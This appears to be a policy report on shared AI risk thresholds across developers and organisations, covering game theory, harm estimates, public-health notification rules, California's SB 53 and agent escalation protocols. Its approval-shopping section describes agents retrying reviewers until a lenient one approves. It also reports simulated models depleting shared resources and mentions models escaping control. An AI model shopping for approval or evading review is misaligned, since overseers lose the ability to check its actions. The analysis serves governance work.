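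Hirshleifer's conclusion about incentives is more encouraging than the first row suggests. Groups come closest to the ideal effort when the weakest member determines the result, because a member that slacks reduces its own protection along with everyone else's. They fall further short when contributions add up, and furthest when only the best effort counts, because each member can then hope that somebody else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

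But this reassurance depends on the members having similar costs and benefits. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the member that gains least from reliability, relative to its cost of effort, sets the reliability of a weakest-link system, and the others have no reason to do more. A developer that bears little of the damage from cyber attacks could be that member. Varian also shows that when costs differ, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs. Adding members makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include a member with low costs.

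Varian finds that a weakest-link group settles on the highest level of effort its least motivated member will accept if one member moves first and the others can see what it has done. If they can't see this, the group could settle at any lower level. Developers could therefore improve on a poor outcome without an enforcer by publishing comparable evidence of their safeguards, but this wouldn't push the least motivated developer beyond the level it will accept.

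### Competition can lower thresholds

Unlike anyone in the examples so far, developers can sometimes profit from a competitor's caution, because a company that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Suppose two developers each earn $50 million while both keep strict thresholds. If one relaxes its threshold alone, it takes $20 million of business from the other, but the extra risk costs each of them $15 million in expected damage, such as from lawsuits and lost public trust. The relaxed developer then earns $55 million and the strict one $15 million. If both relax, neither gains customers, the damage doubles, and each earns $20 million. Each developer is therefore $5 million better off relaxing whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both stayed strict. A developer here gains by breaking its promise even when it trusts the other to keep its own, unlike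 the companies deciding whether to spend $150 on protection.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure because it meets five conditions: there are several independent actors, each can make a choice that harms others, each gains from that choice whatever the others do, everyone would do better if all held back, and there are obstacles to enforcing an agreement. The paper is preliminary, and its claim that voluntary pauses do not happen became outdated when OpenAI paused training in 2026. The pause raises doubts about the third condition in particular, since a company that has just had a serious security failure may lose more by carrying on than by stopping. In the example, relaxing is only $5 million better for a developer than staying strict, so if relaxing also lost it customers worth $6 million, it would do better to stay strict.

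Simulations suggest that agents can compete in this way without being told to. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, in which language models share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues warn that a company that tells its agents to take less would lose out to companies that don't. These results are evidence about agents with little guidance, and a company's board weighs legal and reputational risks that the simulated agents did not face.

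In February 2026, Anthropic made its pause commitment depend on competitors and gave competition as a reason. This is the closest thing to an observed case among developers, and it means the pressure has affected at least one published policy. It is harder to show that competition has weakened a safeguard in use. Anterola and colleagues expect this to happen, but they reason from incentives and do not document a case.

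Standards can also rise through competition. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers had to meet them to sell in its very large market. Other states then adopted California's limits, and companies that already built cleaner cars had less reason to oppose them.

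This can happen only if the strict buyer or government controls access to a market that sellers need and can check what they sell. Sellers must also find it cheaper to make one strict version than several. A retailer as large as Walmart could probably refuse to deal with suppliers whose agents ship goods before the retailer has approved the order, but the small buyer in the server example could not. Even a large customer has little influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, or over attackers who can choose another model. The definition of catastrophic risk that California and New York share may be an early sign of legal standards spreading between states, but it is weak evidence that safeguards have become stricter.

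### Requests go to the easiest approver

Differences between thresholds create another problem, often called approval shopping, when an agent needs someone else's approval and can choose whom to ask.

Suppose ten organisations accept each other's approvals, so an agent may proceed once any one of them says yes. Nine of them wrongly approve 2% of harmful requests, but the tenth, which is short of staff, approves 30%. If requests went to the ten at random, 4.8% of the harmful ones would get through. An agent that has learned which organisation is lenient can go there first, where a harmful request has a 30% chance of approval. If it asks each organisation in turn until one agrees, the chance rises to about 42%, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

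An auditor who checked only the average error rate of 4.8% would miss most of this danger. Even without any intent to deceive, an agent that treats each refusal as an obstacle and tries the next route will eventually find the lenient organisation. An agent that prefers whoever answers fastest may find it sooner, since a reviewer who barely reads the requests can answer quickly.

Moving the decision to a higher level doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law on an international matter, the country that views an act most favourably is the most likely to allow it. The same problem then arises between countries, and a company that can choose where to operate can take its request to the most permissive country.

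Earlier refusals are useful to a reviewer, but the requester has an incentive to withhold them. A reviewer that knew nine others had already refused would have good reason to doubt its own approval, just as an organisation should hesitate when it is the only one in favour. A shared record of refusals would provide this information, but only if agents kept the same identity from one request to the next. Reid and colleagues raise this problem for reputation systems, which an agent can evade by returning under a new identity.

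Approval shopping by AI agents between organisations is still only a prediction. Google DeepMind points out that attackers can switch to a less protected model. Their incentive is similar, but they are looking for a tool that will comply and don't need an organisation's approval.

### One over-sensitive organisation can flood the others

The failures above come from organisations that are too permissive. An organisation that is too cautious can also weaken everyone's protection if it sends its partners more warnings than they can read.

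The comparison used earlier to set a threshold shows why this might happen. It weighs a human's time against the harm from a mistake, but if the human works for another organisation, the sender loses nothing by using that time. By this comparison, the sender should send an alert unless it is completely certain.

Suppose a company's security team can read 100 alerts a day. Nine partners each send it ten a day, of which two are real, so the team reads all 90 and finds 18 real incidents. A tenth partner with a very low threshold then joins and sends 910 alerts a day, of which 12 are real. The team now receives 1,000 alerts, of which 30 are real. If it reads 100 at random, it will find three real incidents on average, down from 18 before the tenth partner joined.

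If an alert takes $5 of someone's time to read and a missed incident costs $1,000, the alert is worth reading when it has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. About 1.3% of the tenth partner's alerts are real, so each might look worth reading on its own. But once the team has no time left, reading one means skipping another. An alert from one of the original nine partners has a 20% chance of being real, so skipping it has an expected cost of $200.

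Reid and colleagues expect the volume of agents' activity to remain one of the main strains on human oversight when several organisations share a system, as it already tires reviewers inside single organisations. They also recommend that members report incidents to each other, because otherwise several companies may each have to discover the same failure. Such reporting would make companies less likely to miss warnings, but each company would also receive more of them. The idea that AI organisations will flood each other with alerts is still a prediction, and few of them exchange enough alerts to test it.

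The receiving company can protect itself by reading alerts from reliable partners first. It would then find all 18 of the original incidents again and have time left to read ten of the tenth partner's 910 alerts. On most days it would miss all 12 of that partner's real warnings, even if one of them concerned the most serious incident of the day.

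## Common thresholds: how a shared minimum is set and what it costs

A shared minimum is a common threshold that every member must meet and may exceed. It could reduce several of these failures by raising the most permissive member's threshold and giving each company some assurance that its partners protect themselves too.

Suppose the buyer and supplier in the server example trade on a marketplace that requires a person on each side to approve any order above $25,000. Someone at the supplier must then approve the $30,000 order before the servers ship. The buyer can keep its own limit of $10,000. A uniform rule would instead set both companies' limits at $25,000, and the buyer would lose its check on a $15,000 order.

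The two companies also have to measure orders in the same way. If one counts each invoice separately and the other adds up everything a customer orders in a day, four invoices of $7,500 exceed the minimum only at the second company. Anterola and colleagues therefore define harmonisation as a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure. Outsiders could then compare and audit developers' thresholds even before any body had the power to enforce them.

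### Expected harm as a common unit

To compare thresholds based on capability with those based on harm, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (*N*) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*):

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the differences for all kinds of attack, and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model.

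One of their ten kinds of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half of which would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They also assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

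The calculation excludes the original $100 billion because that harm would have happened anyway. But it assumes the model helps only with the 5,000 new attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

Across all ten kinds of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. This figure assumes that any customer can use the model through a public connection, so that kind of release has a multiplier of 1.

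| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Lets any customer use it | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Lets any customer use it, with safety filters | About 0.58 | $39.3 billion |
| Lets only vetted customers use it | About 0.005 | $0.32 billion |
| Keeps it for its own staff | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, taken from California law. To stay below the benchmark, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public release gives them. An auditor could use that figure as a target when checking how well the developer vets customers and how often users get around its filters.

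All these parameters are the paper's own illustrative estimates, and the paper warns against using them to decide on a release. The multipliers have no source. Because the interval around the baseline is wide, the estimated added harm from a public release ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The whole range is above the benchmark, but the favourable result for vetted customers depends heavily on a guessed multiplier. The estimate also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

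The success rate is just as uncertain. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. When the paper instead multiplies the chances of success at each phase, it gets 8.4%, which would cut the ransomware figure from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The paper reports this discrepancy but doesn't resolve it.

The dollar estimate is also poor at separating dangerous models from safer ones. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, almost all of it through simpler crimes. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed trigger on the simulated attack instead. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete all 32 steps at least some of the time. This is the lowest of several proposed levels, and no model from before 2026 had reached it.

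For the results to be comparable, every developer must give its model the same computing budget, because models perform better with more. The number of attempts also matters, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 64% in twenty. To guard against a lucky result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success always meets that requirement, so the safeguard has no effect.

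The proposed minimum would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to respond to their models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy did not require a response because it had no cyber threshold.

### Why the method gives no figure for biology

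The same formula could in principle measure the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed, or how much harm a successful attack would do. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the probabilities multiply. If someone has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing all the later stages, their overall chance of success is 0.5%. A model that guaranteed correct planning would raise this only to 1%. Progress on the practical stages would matter much more, but existing tests mostly measure knowledge. On one virology test, leading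 models score about 52% and experts about 22%.

The paper calls for a test that covers the whole process, that outsiders have validated, and that models can't already pass easily. No such test exists, but the closest are Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. The paper specifies what a biological threshold should eventually measure but gives no figure that a developer could apply today.

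### A speed limit for AI research

For models that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving rather than estimating harm, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other danger.

Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at twice the normal rate, measured over a year, and OpenAI's to five times the normal rate for several months. If "several" means three, the two are equivalent, because a year at double speed gives 12 extra months of progress and three months at five times the speed gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. The paper proposes OpenAI's threshold as the common minimum because it takes a more advanced model to trigger, so all three leading developers should be able to accept it.

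Progress here means the rise in a company's score on an index that combines many AI tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well below the limit of five times. But the earlier trend is based on only two models, and the index can't show whether AI caused the acceleration. The authors reply that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause.

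### A common trigger for disease outbreaks

Countries have applied a common threshold to health emergencies since 2007. The International Health Regulations are legally binding on 196 states, according to PINA, a Pacific news outlet. Each state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern. The state itself judges whether an event qualifies, using four questions in Annex 2. Its designated national office, called a focal point, sends the notification.

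Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the questions on 175 past disease events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time, and a panel of three experts judged the outcomes in hindsight.

| Annex 2 question | How often the first answer matched the outcome |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 50% |
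| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | 58% |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | 81% |
| Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? | 96% |

*Global Public Health Security* explains that a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment if the answer to at least two questions is yes. A state must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* adds that a state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event before the 24 hours begin, so it can take three days to warn WHO without breaking the rules.

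The questions cover more than infections. By December 2011, the United States had reported events including an oil spill and contamination of the blood thinner heparin, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* describes notifying WHO and declaring an emergency as separate steps, with the declaration left to WHO's Director-General. The threshold for a warning can therefore be much lower than the threshold for an international response.

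In the test by Edelstein and colleagues, the questions flagged 124 of the 175 events. These included 44 of the 46 events that experts considered to be of international concern, and the other 80 were false alarms. A missed pandemic does far more harm than an unnecessary notification, so this is a reasonable balance while few notifications arrive. Edelstein and colleagues warn that false alarms could become a problem if the number of notifications grew, as in the example of the security team with too many alerts. Real officials would probably discard some of the weaker cases before applying the questions.

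Different people also need to apply a common rule in the same way. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to national focal points in 2009 and received answers from 142 states. On six events, between 76% and 91% of focal points agreed that the state should notify WHO. On the other four, they were almost evenly split, with a median of 55% choosing the more common answer.

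One of the contested events involved bacteria that no antibiotic could kill. Most focal points considered it serious but disagreed about whether it was unusual, and their answer to that question determined whether they would notify. About 64% also broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, for example by answering yes to two questions and then deciding not to notify. Procedures varied even within one country. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*, a 2009 survey of American state health departments, found that 25% reported using WHO's procedure to assess events and 28% reported using one of their own.

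Agreement that an event qualifies doesn't ensure a prompt warning. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) found that 89% of focal points considered the 24-hour limit reasonable. But 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO, so their warnings had to wait for escalation inside the government.

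Ten years later, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, asked 121 focal points what affected how quickly they notified WHO. They gave these reasons, among others:

- 53% were concerned about how WHO would use the information.
- 41% lacked the authority to notify, and 41% cited political challenges.
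- 40% were concerned about their country's public image, and 33% about tourism or trade.

About 28% said they usually took 48 to 72 hours after deciding that an event was notifiable, well over the limit. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. Both surveys were voluntary and relied on officials' own accounts, so they probably understate delay and concealment.

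The Regulations partly compensate for governments that do not report health risks by requiring other states to report them. A state that receives evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, must tell WHO within 24 hours.

After the pandemic, states adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR), and these took effect in most WHO member states on 19 September 2025. According to PINA, the amendments require each state to designate a National IHR Authority and define a new category called a "pandemic emergency". South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out that they give WHO no new powers. A national authority might help focal points that can't get clearance, but it doesn't reduce a government's fear of losing trade.

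Evidence from public health suggests that organisations can share a trigger without giving up control of their own decisions, and that they will mostly agree on obvious cases. A common trigger for AI agents could be applied more consistently if it relied on things software can measure, such as the size of a payment. But a company that expects to lose customers if it issues a warning has much the same reason to delay as a country that fears losing tourists.

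### How the law defines a catastrophe

Governments can also set a common definition for all developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, applies the law's limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage to a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

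- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is already public in a similar form.

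These conditions make the definition narrower than the dollar figures suggest. A thousand frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would meet the definition. A cyber attack in which a criminal closely supervised the model might also fall outside the second category, since the model would have acted with human oversight. In the harmonisation paper, Anterola and colleagues add up harm from many small attacks over a year, so they use the law's $1 billion figure only as a rough benchmark, not as a legal test.

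SB 53 doesn't create a common threshold either. It requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, but each developer defines its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a shared minimum. An analysis for the California Assembly described the approach as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed.

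Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, which gives the two states a basis for a common threshold. Developers could still use different tests to decide whether a model might cause harm on that scale.

### What common thresholds cost

If every developer relies on the same test, they all miss the risks it doesn't measure. The simulated attack in the harmonisation paper always starts from the same entry point to keep results comparable, so it reveals little about a model's ability to trick an employee into letting it in. Yet about 73% of the paper's estimated harm comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud. A model that was excellent at fraud but poor at moving through a network could stay below the trigger at every developer. Organisations that adopt a shared minimum can still run other tests, which is a major advantage over a uniform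 rule, but only if they keep funding those tests.

Stricter developers may relax their safeguards once meeting the minimum is enough to call themselves safe. In the earlier example, three models' safeguards stop 90%, 80% and 30% of attempted misuse. Suppose the developers agree on a minimum of 60%. If attackers all choose the weakest model, protection doubles from 30% to 60%, whether or not the stricter developers relax. If attackers are spread evenly across the models, protection rises from 67% to 77% when the stricter developers keep their safeguards, but falls to 60% when they drop to the minimum. A minimum is therefore most useful against attackers who seek out the weakest model, and most harmful where each developer's extra effort protects its own share of the public.

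The method for choosing a minimum can also make it weak. The proposed limit for AI research is the version that all three developers should already be able to accept, so it requires little of any of them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related objection to adopting California's law nationally, arguing that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. A national law could also prevent states from requiring more than its minimum.

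Common rules are slow to change because many members have to agree. The health regulations of 1969 covered only three diseases, and states didn't replace that list with general questions until 2005. AI changes faster. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the simulated network attack, and two months later Mythos Preview completed six. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

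Haustein and colleagues regard the generality of the health regulations as a major strength because it lets them cover unforeseen threats. But that generality also left officials split on whether resistant bacteria were "unusual". A numerical threshold avoids that disagreement but needs more frequent revision. This suggests that organisations should agree on a broad long-term purpose and let a smaller technical group update the tests.

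A precise threshold is also easier to game. If a new model scores 25 points higher than its predecessor after 100 days, and that is 5.6 times the earlier trend, it exceeds the AI research limit of five times the trend. If the company waits another 12 days to release the same model, the rate falls just below the limit. Anterola and colleagues recognise that companies could delay releases to stay under the limit, and suggest that outside auditors may need to measure models before release. The health regulations can be gamed differently, since a government that wants to avoid notifying WHO can answer no to a vague question.

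Antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree on. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or restrict supply, because customers then lose the benefits of competition. Agreeing on a common test seems to carry relatively little legal risk, since each developer still decides what to release. An agreement to hold back every model that crosses a threshold is legally riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy, even if the purpose is safety. Developers would probably face less legal risk if a government set the threshold.

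Deployers face the same problem when they negotiate together. An October 2026 opinion article in the Observer urges the largest banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum requirements for the AI products they buy, within the limits of antitrust law. It also describes how financial firms share information without agreeing on how much risk each should take. Since 2002 they have used common definitions to pool anonymous records of operational losses through the association ORX. ORX's banking database now contains more than a million events.

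Pooling payment records could help companies set limits for their agents. Ten companies with 300 error-free payments each could together reach the 3,000 that one company would need to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. This works only if they run similar agents on similar payments and count mistakes the same way.

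## What an escalation message carries and what agent protocols can express

A common threshold can determine when a person has to decide, but the company that needs the decision still has to get the other company to wait. In the server purchase, the buyer's agent paused its payment at 9 a.m. without telling the supplier, so the supplier shipped the servers at 1 p.m. A message could have prevented the shipment if the supplier had understood it and agreed to wait in time.

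### What a stranger needs to know

Inside one company an escalation can be short because the manager who receives it already knows the agent, the supplier and the spending rules. The supplier's staff don't know the buyer's agent or spending rules, so they would need about seven pieces of information to act on the buyer's request without phoning to ask what it means. The details of this example are invented.

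| Item | What the buyer's agent sends |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | The purchasing agent, on behalf of the buyer's procurement department |
| Proposed action | Buy servers for $30,000 under order 4417, and ship nothing yet |
| Reason | The order needs a manager's approval |
| Evidence | The terms that the two agents agreed at 9 a.m. |
| Deadline | 9 a.m. tomorrow |
| Who may decide | The procurement manager or, if she is away, the finance director |
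| Timeout rule | No answer by the deadline means no order |

The first item requires more than an agent's name. A person may delegate a job to one agent, which delegates part of it to a second agent, which then contacts a supplier. Tallam points out that existing authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller in such a chain. The supplier would then know which agent sent the message but not whether anyone had given that agent the authority it claims.

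The reason can be vague. The supplier has to know that an approval is outstanding, but the buyer can keep its $10,000 limit confidential.

The deadline and the timeout rule are easy to confuse. In the original example, both companies had a deadline, but the buyer treated silence as a refusal and the supplier treated it as permission to ship. Giving the supplier only a deadline would not have resolved that conflict.

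Suppose the buyer's agent sends this message at 9 a.m. The supplier's software finds order 4417 and checks the request against the supplier's own terms. It can't reserve the servers for 24 hours, so it replies that it will hold them until 5 p.m. and then release them to other customers. If the buyer doesn't reply, neither company now treats the order as a sale. The procurement manager refuses at 3 p.m., the buyer's agent passes this on, and the servers never leave the warehouse. If she had approved the order at 6 p.m. instead, the buyer would have lost the servers, but nobody would have had to recall a lorry.

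The supplier's reply matters as much as the request. Without a reply, the buyer wouldn't know whether the message had arrived or how long the manager really had. Even a refusal to wait would be useful, because the buyer could then cancel before 1 p.m. But the message, however complete, doesn't oblige the supplier to agree to anything.

### Five protocols with no escalation message

Agents from different companies communicate through protocols, which are published rules for the format and order of messages. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026 against six criteria:

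- Membership: the protocol defines how participants join, leave and receive roles.
- Deliberation: participants can make structured arguments and challenge each other's claims.
- Voting: the protocol defines how a group combines its members' preferences.
- Dissent preservation: the record of a decision keeps minority views.
- Human escalation: the protocol defines when and how a decision goes to a human with authority.
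- Audit and replay: the protocol produces a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision.

A protocol scores 2 for meeting a criterion in full, 1 for meeting part of it and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 12.

| Protocol | Purpose | Score | Criteria met in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | Connect an agent to tools and data | 1 | Audit |
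| Agent-to-Agent (A2A), from Google | Find another agent and delegate a task to it | 1 | Membership |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), from IBM Research | Exchange structured messages, such as offers and counter-offers | 2 | Membership, deliberation |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Route messages to the right agent | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard | Record agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain | 2 | Membership, audit |

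No protocol meets any criterion in full, and all five score zero for human escalation, as they do for voting and dissent.

The totals are a poor guide to whether a protocol suits two companies that want to trade. Engineers designed these protocols to connect agents, and a buyer and a supplier don't need to hold a vote. The zero for escalation is more relevant. Any of the five could carry the buyer's message as ordinary text or data, as Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge, but the supplier's software would have no standard way to recognise it as a request to hold an order, check that it was complete, or act on it. Each pair of companies would first have to agree on a format, and companies that have never dealt with each other won't have done so.

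### Does asking the user count?

MCP is the hardest protocol to score. Since June 2025 it has included elicitation, a feature that lets the server behind a tool ask the agent's user for information. If the supplier offered its ordering system as an MCP tool, its server could ask for confirmation when the buyer's agent tried to place the $30,000 order, and a person at the buyer could accept, decline or cancel. If that person happened to be the procurement manager, the question would have been enough to stop the shipment.

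Kang and Diponegoro still mark escalation as absent, because elicitation collects input from a user and does not send a decision to someone with authority when risk is high or confidence is low. In the example, the server can't ask for the procurement manager, and the answer doesn't show whether she or a junior clerk gave it. An agent that runs overnight may also have no user to ask.

However, the score is harsher than their rules require. A protocol gets one point for covering part of a criterion, and ERC-8004 earns its point for audit only because blockchains keep permanent records. MCP's elicitation pauses an action until a human answers, which is surely part of an escalation, so MCP should also get a point, for a total of 2. The practical finding would stay the same, since the part MCP lacks is the one an unfamiliar organisation depends on.

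A2A has a similar feature that their analysis doesn't discuss. A task can enter a state that signals it needs more input, and it waits there until the input arrives. The supplier would learn that work had paused, but not who has the authority to decide or when the wait will end.

MCP's November 2025 revision narrows the gap a little by letting a server send the user to a web page for sensitive steps such as payments. A supplier could require a login on that page to find out who was answering, but it would have to build that check itself. The revision therefore makes an escalation easier to build but does not define one.

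In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro estimated that the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months, mainly through A2A's extension mechanism, which allows new message types and states. After more than six months, nobody had yet used the mechanism for governance. But ERC-8004 added reputation records within about six months of researchers pointing out that agent protocols lacked them.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism

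*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for filling the gap. HEM relies on enforcement software between the agent and the records it tries to change. The agent can request an escalation, but it can't refuse one or proceed during one.

An escalation request in HEM covers most of the seven items in the buyer's message. It identifies the agent's session and the authority the agent acts under, summarises the agent's goal and proposed action, and gives the agent's stated confidence. It also includes the cause of the escalation, an ordered list of people to contact, and the time each of them has to respond. It does not include the timeout rule, which the company has to set in advance in its own configuration, where a supplier couldn't read it.

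The enforcement software is always in one of five states. It starts as inactive. When the $30,000 order exceeds the buyer's limit, the state changes to pending, and the software rejects every change to the order, including changes that the buyer's policy would normally allow. The agent can still read records and make plans. A valid decision changes the state to resolved and then back to inactive. If a person does not decide in time, the state changes to timeout, and the software contacts the next person within 30 seconds and returns to pending. Once nobody is left on the list, the state changes to chain exhausted.

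The person who receives the request can choose from six decisions:

| Decision | What it would mean in the server purchase |
|---|---|
| Approve | The manager accepts the order, and the software then checks it against company policy |
| Approve with constraints | She accepts it on a condition, such as a right to return the servers |
| Redirect | She tells the agent to do something else, such as ask for a smaller quote |
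| Terminate | She ends the agent's session and revokes its authority, and must give a reason |
| Defer | She takes more time, once, up to the length of her original allowance |
| Approve with payment | She gives the agent more of a resource it has run short of, such as computing budget |

The list has no option to simply refuse, so a manager who doesn't want the servers has to redirect the agent or end its whole session. In a revision dated 30 June 2026, Sato adds a "deny" option for cases where the software asks a person to clarify or confirm an action beforehand. But the revision keeps the older rule that the software must reject any decision outside the original list, so two developers could disagree about whether it should accept "deny".

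The timeout rules are stricter than those of the companies in the example. Each person gets at least 60 seconds to answer. When the time runs out, the software can contact the next person, suspend the order, end the session or approve automatically. Sato bars automatic approval when the company's own policy sent the action to a human, and for any action type the company has classed as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the software can only suspend the order or end the session, and it suspends by default. A suspended order stays frozen until somebody resolves it by hand.

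The June revision could cut these times short. If a person hasn't responded for five minutes, the software sends a reminder, and after three unanswered reminders it must treat that person's time as used up, however much is left. At the default setting, the procurement manager's 24 hours could shrink to about a quarter of an hour. Her refusal at 3 p.m. would come long after the request had moved on to the finance director. A buyer that notices the problem can avoid it by spacing the reminders about eight hours apart.

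HEM would not have stopped the servers from leaving, because the pending state freezes only what the buyer's enforcement software controls. Sato lists how to pass a pending state from one administrative domain to another as an open issue. The candidate solution is an existing standard for sharing security events. The buyer's software would send a signed notice that the order is pending, and the supplier's enforcement software would continue the escalation. This leaves open whether the supplier must freeze its side, and whose list of people and timeout rule apply. The 30 June version adds ten new types of interaction but still defers the question to a later document.

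HEM is also a long way from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and an individual draft has no IETF endorsement. Sato intends HEM for the standards track, but the IETF listing for the 10 June version shows no intended status. The current version expires on 30 December 2026 unless Sato replaces it. Sato mentions a guest-services agent that contacts people through WhatsApp and LINE, but it comes from the same project, so it doesn't show that anyone else uses HEM.

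### Recording a decision or asking for one

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol*, or CHAP, puts more emphasis on recording decisions than on enforcing holds. Each message identifies its sender, recipient, time and task. A reviewer can approve, reject, abstain, escalate, or approve an edited version, in which case the record shows what changed and why. Abstaining and escalating are separate events because a reviewer's considered judgement that they should not decide can otherwise look the same as a timeout or a crash. This is useful to the supplier, who can expect somebody else to decide after an abstention, which may not happen after a crash.

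CHAP lets each operator decide when to escalate. It also partly addresses the zero scores for MCP and A2A, because its developers have built adapters that let software using either protocol send CHAP messages. An escalation format can therefore be added to the existing protocols without replacing them.

Using CHAP across two companies is harder. If they share one workspace, they have to trust whoever runs its Coordinator. If each runs its own Coordinator for the same workspace and the connection between them fails, the buyer's Coordinator could record a refusal while the supplier's records a shipment. CHAP would detect afterwards that the two records did not match, but people would have to sort out the consequences.

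CHAP is also a draft, at version 0.2. The project has produced two working implementations in different programming languages, and both pass the same tests. This shows that software can follow the specification, but not that other organisations have adopted it.

An older standard already lets one organisation ask another's staff for approval. The OpenID Foundation finished *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA) in 2021 for cases where the person who must approve a request isn't using the device that sent it. The supplier's system would send a request to the buyer's identity provider, the service that handles the buyer's logins. The request would include a hint about whom to contact and a short message such as the order number. The identity provider would then send an approval prompt to the procurement manager's phone. The supplier receives a token, a piece of data that proves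 the approval, if she agrees, and an error if she refuses or the request expires.

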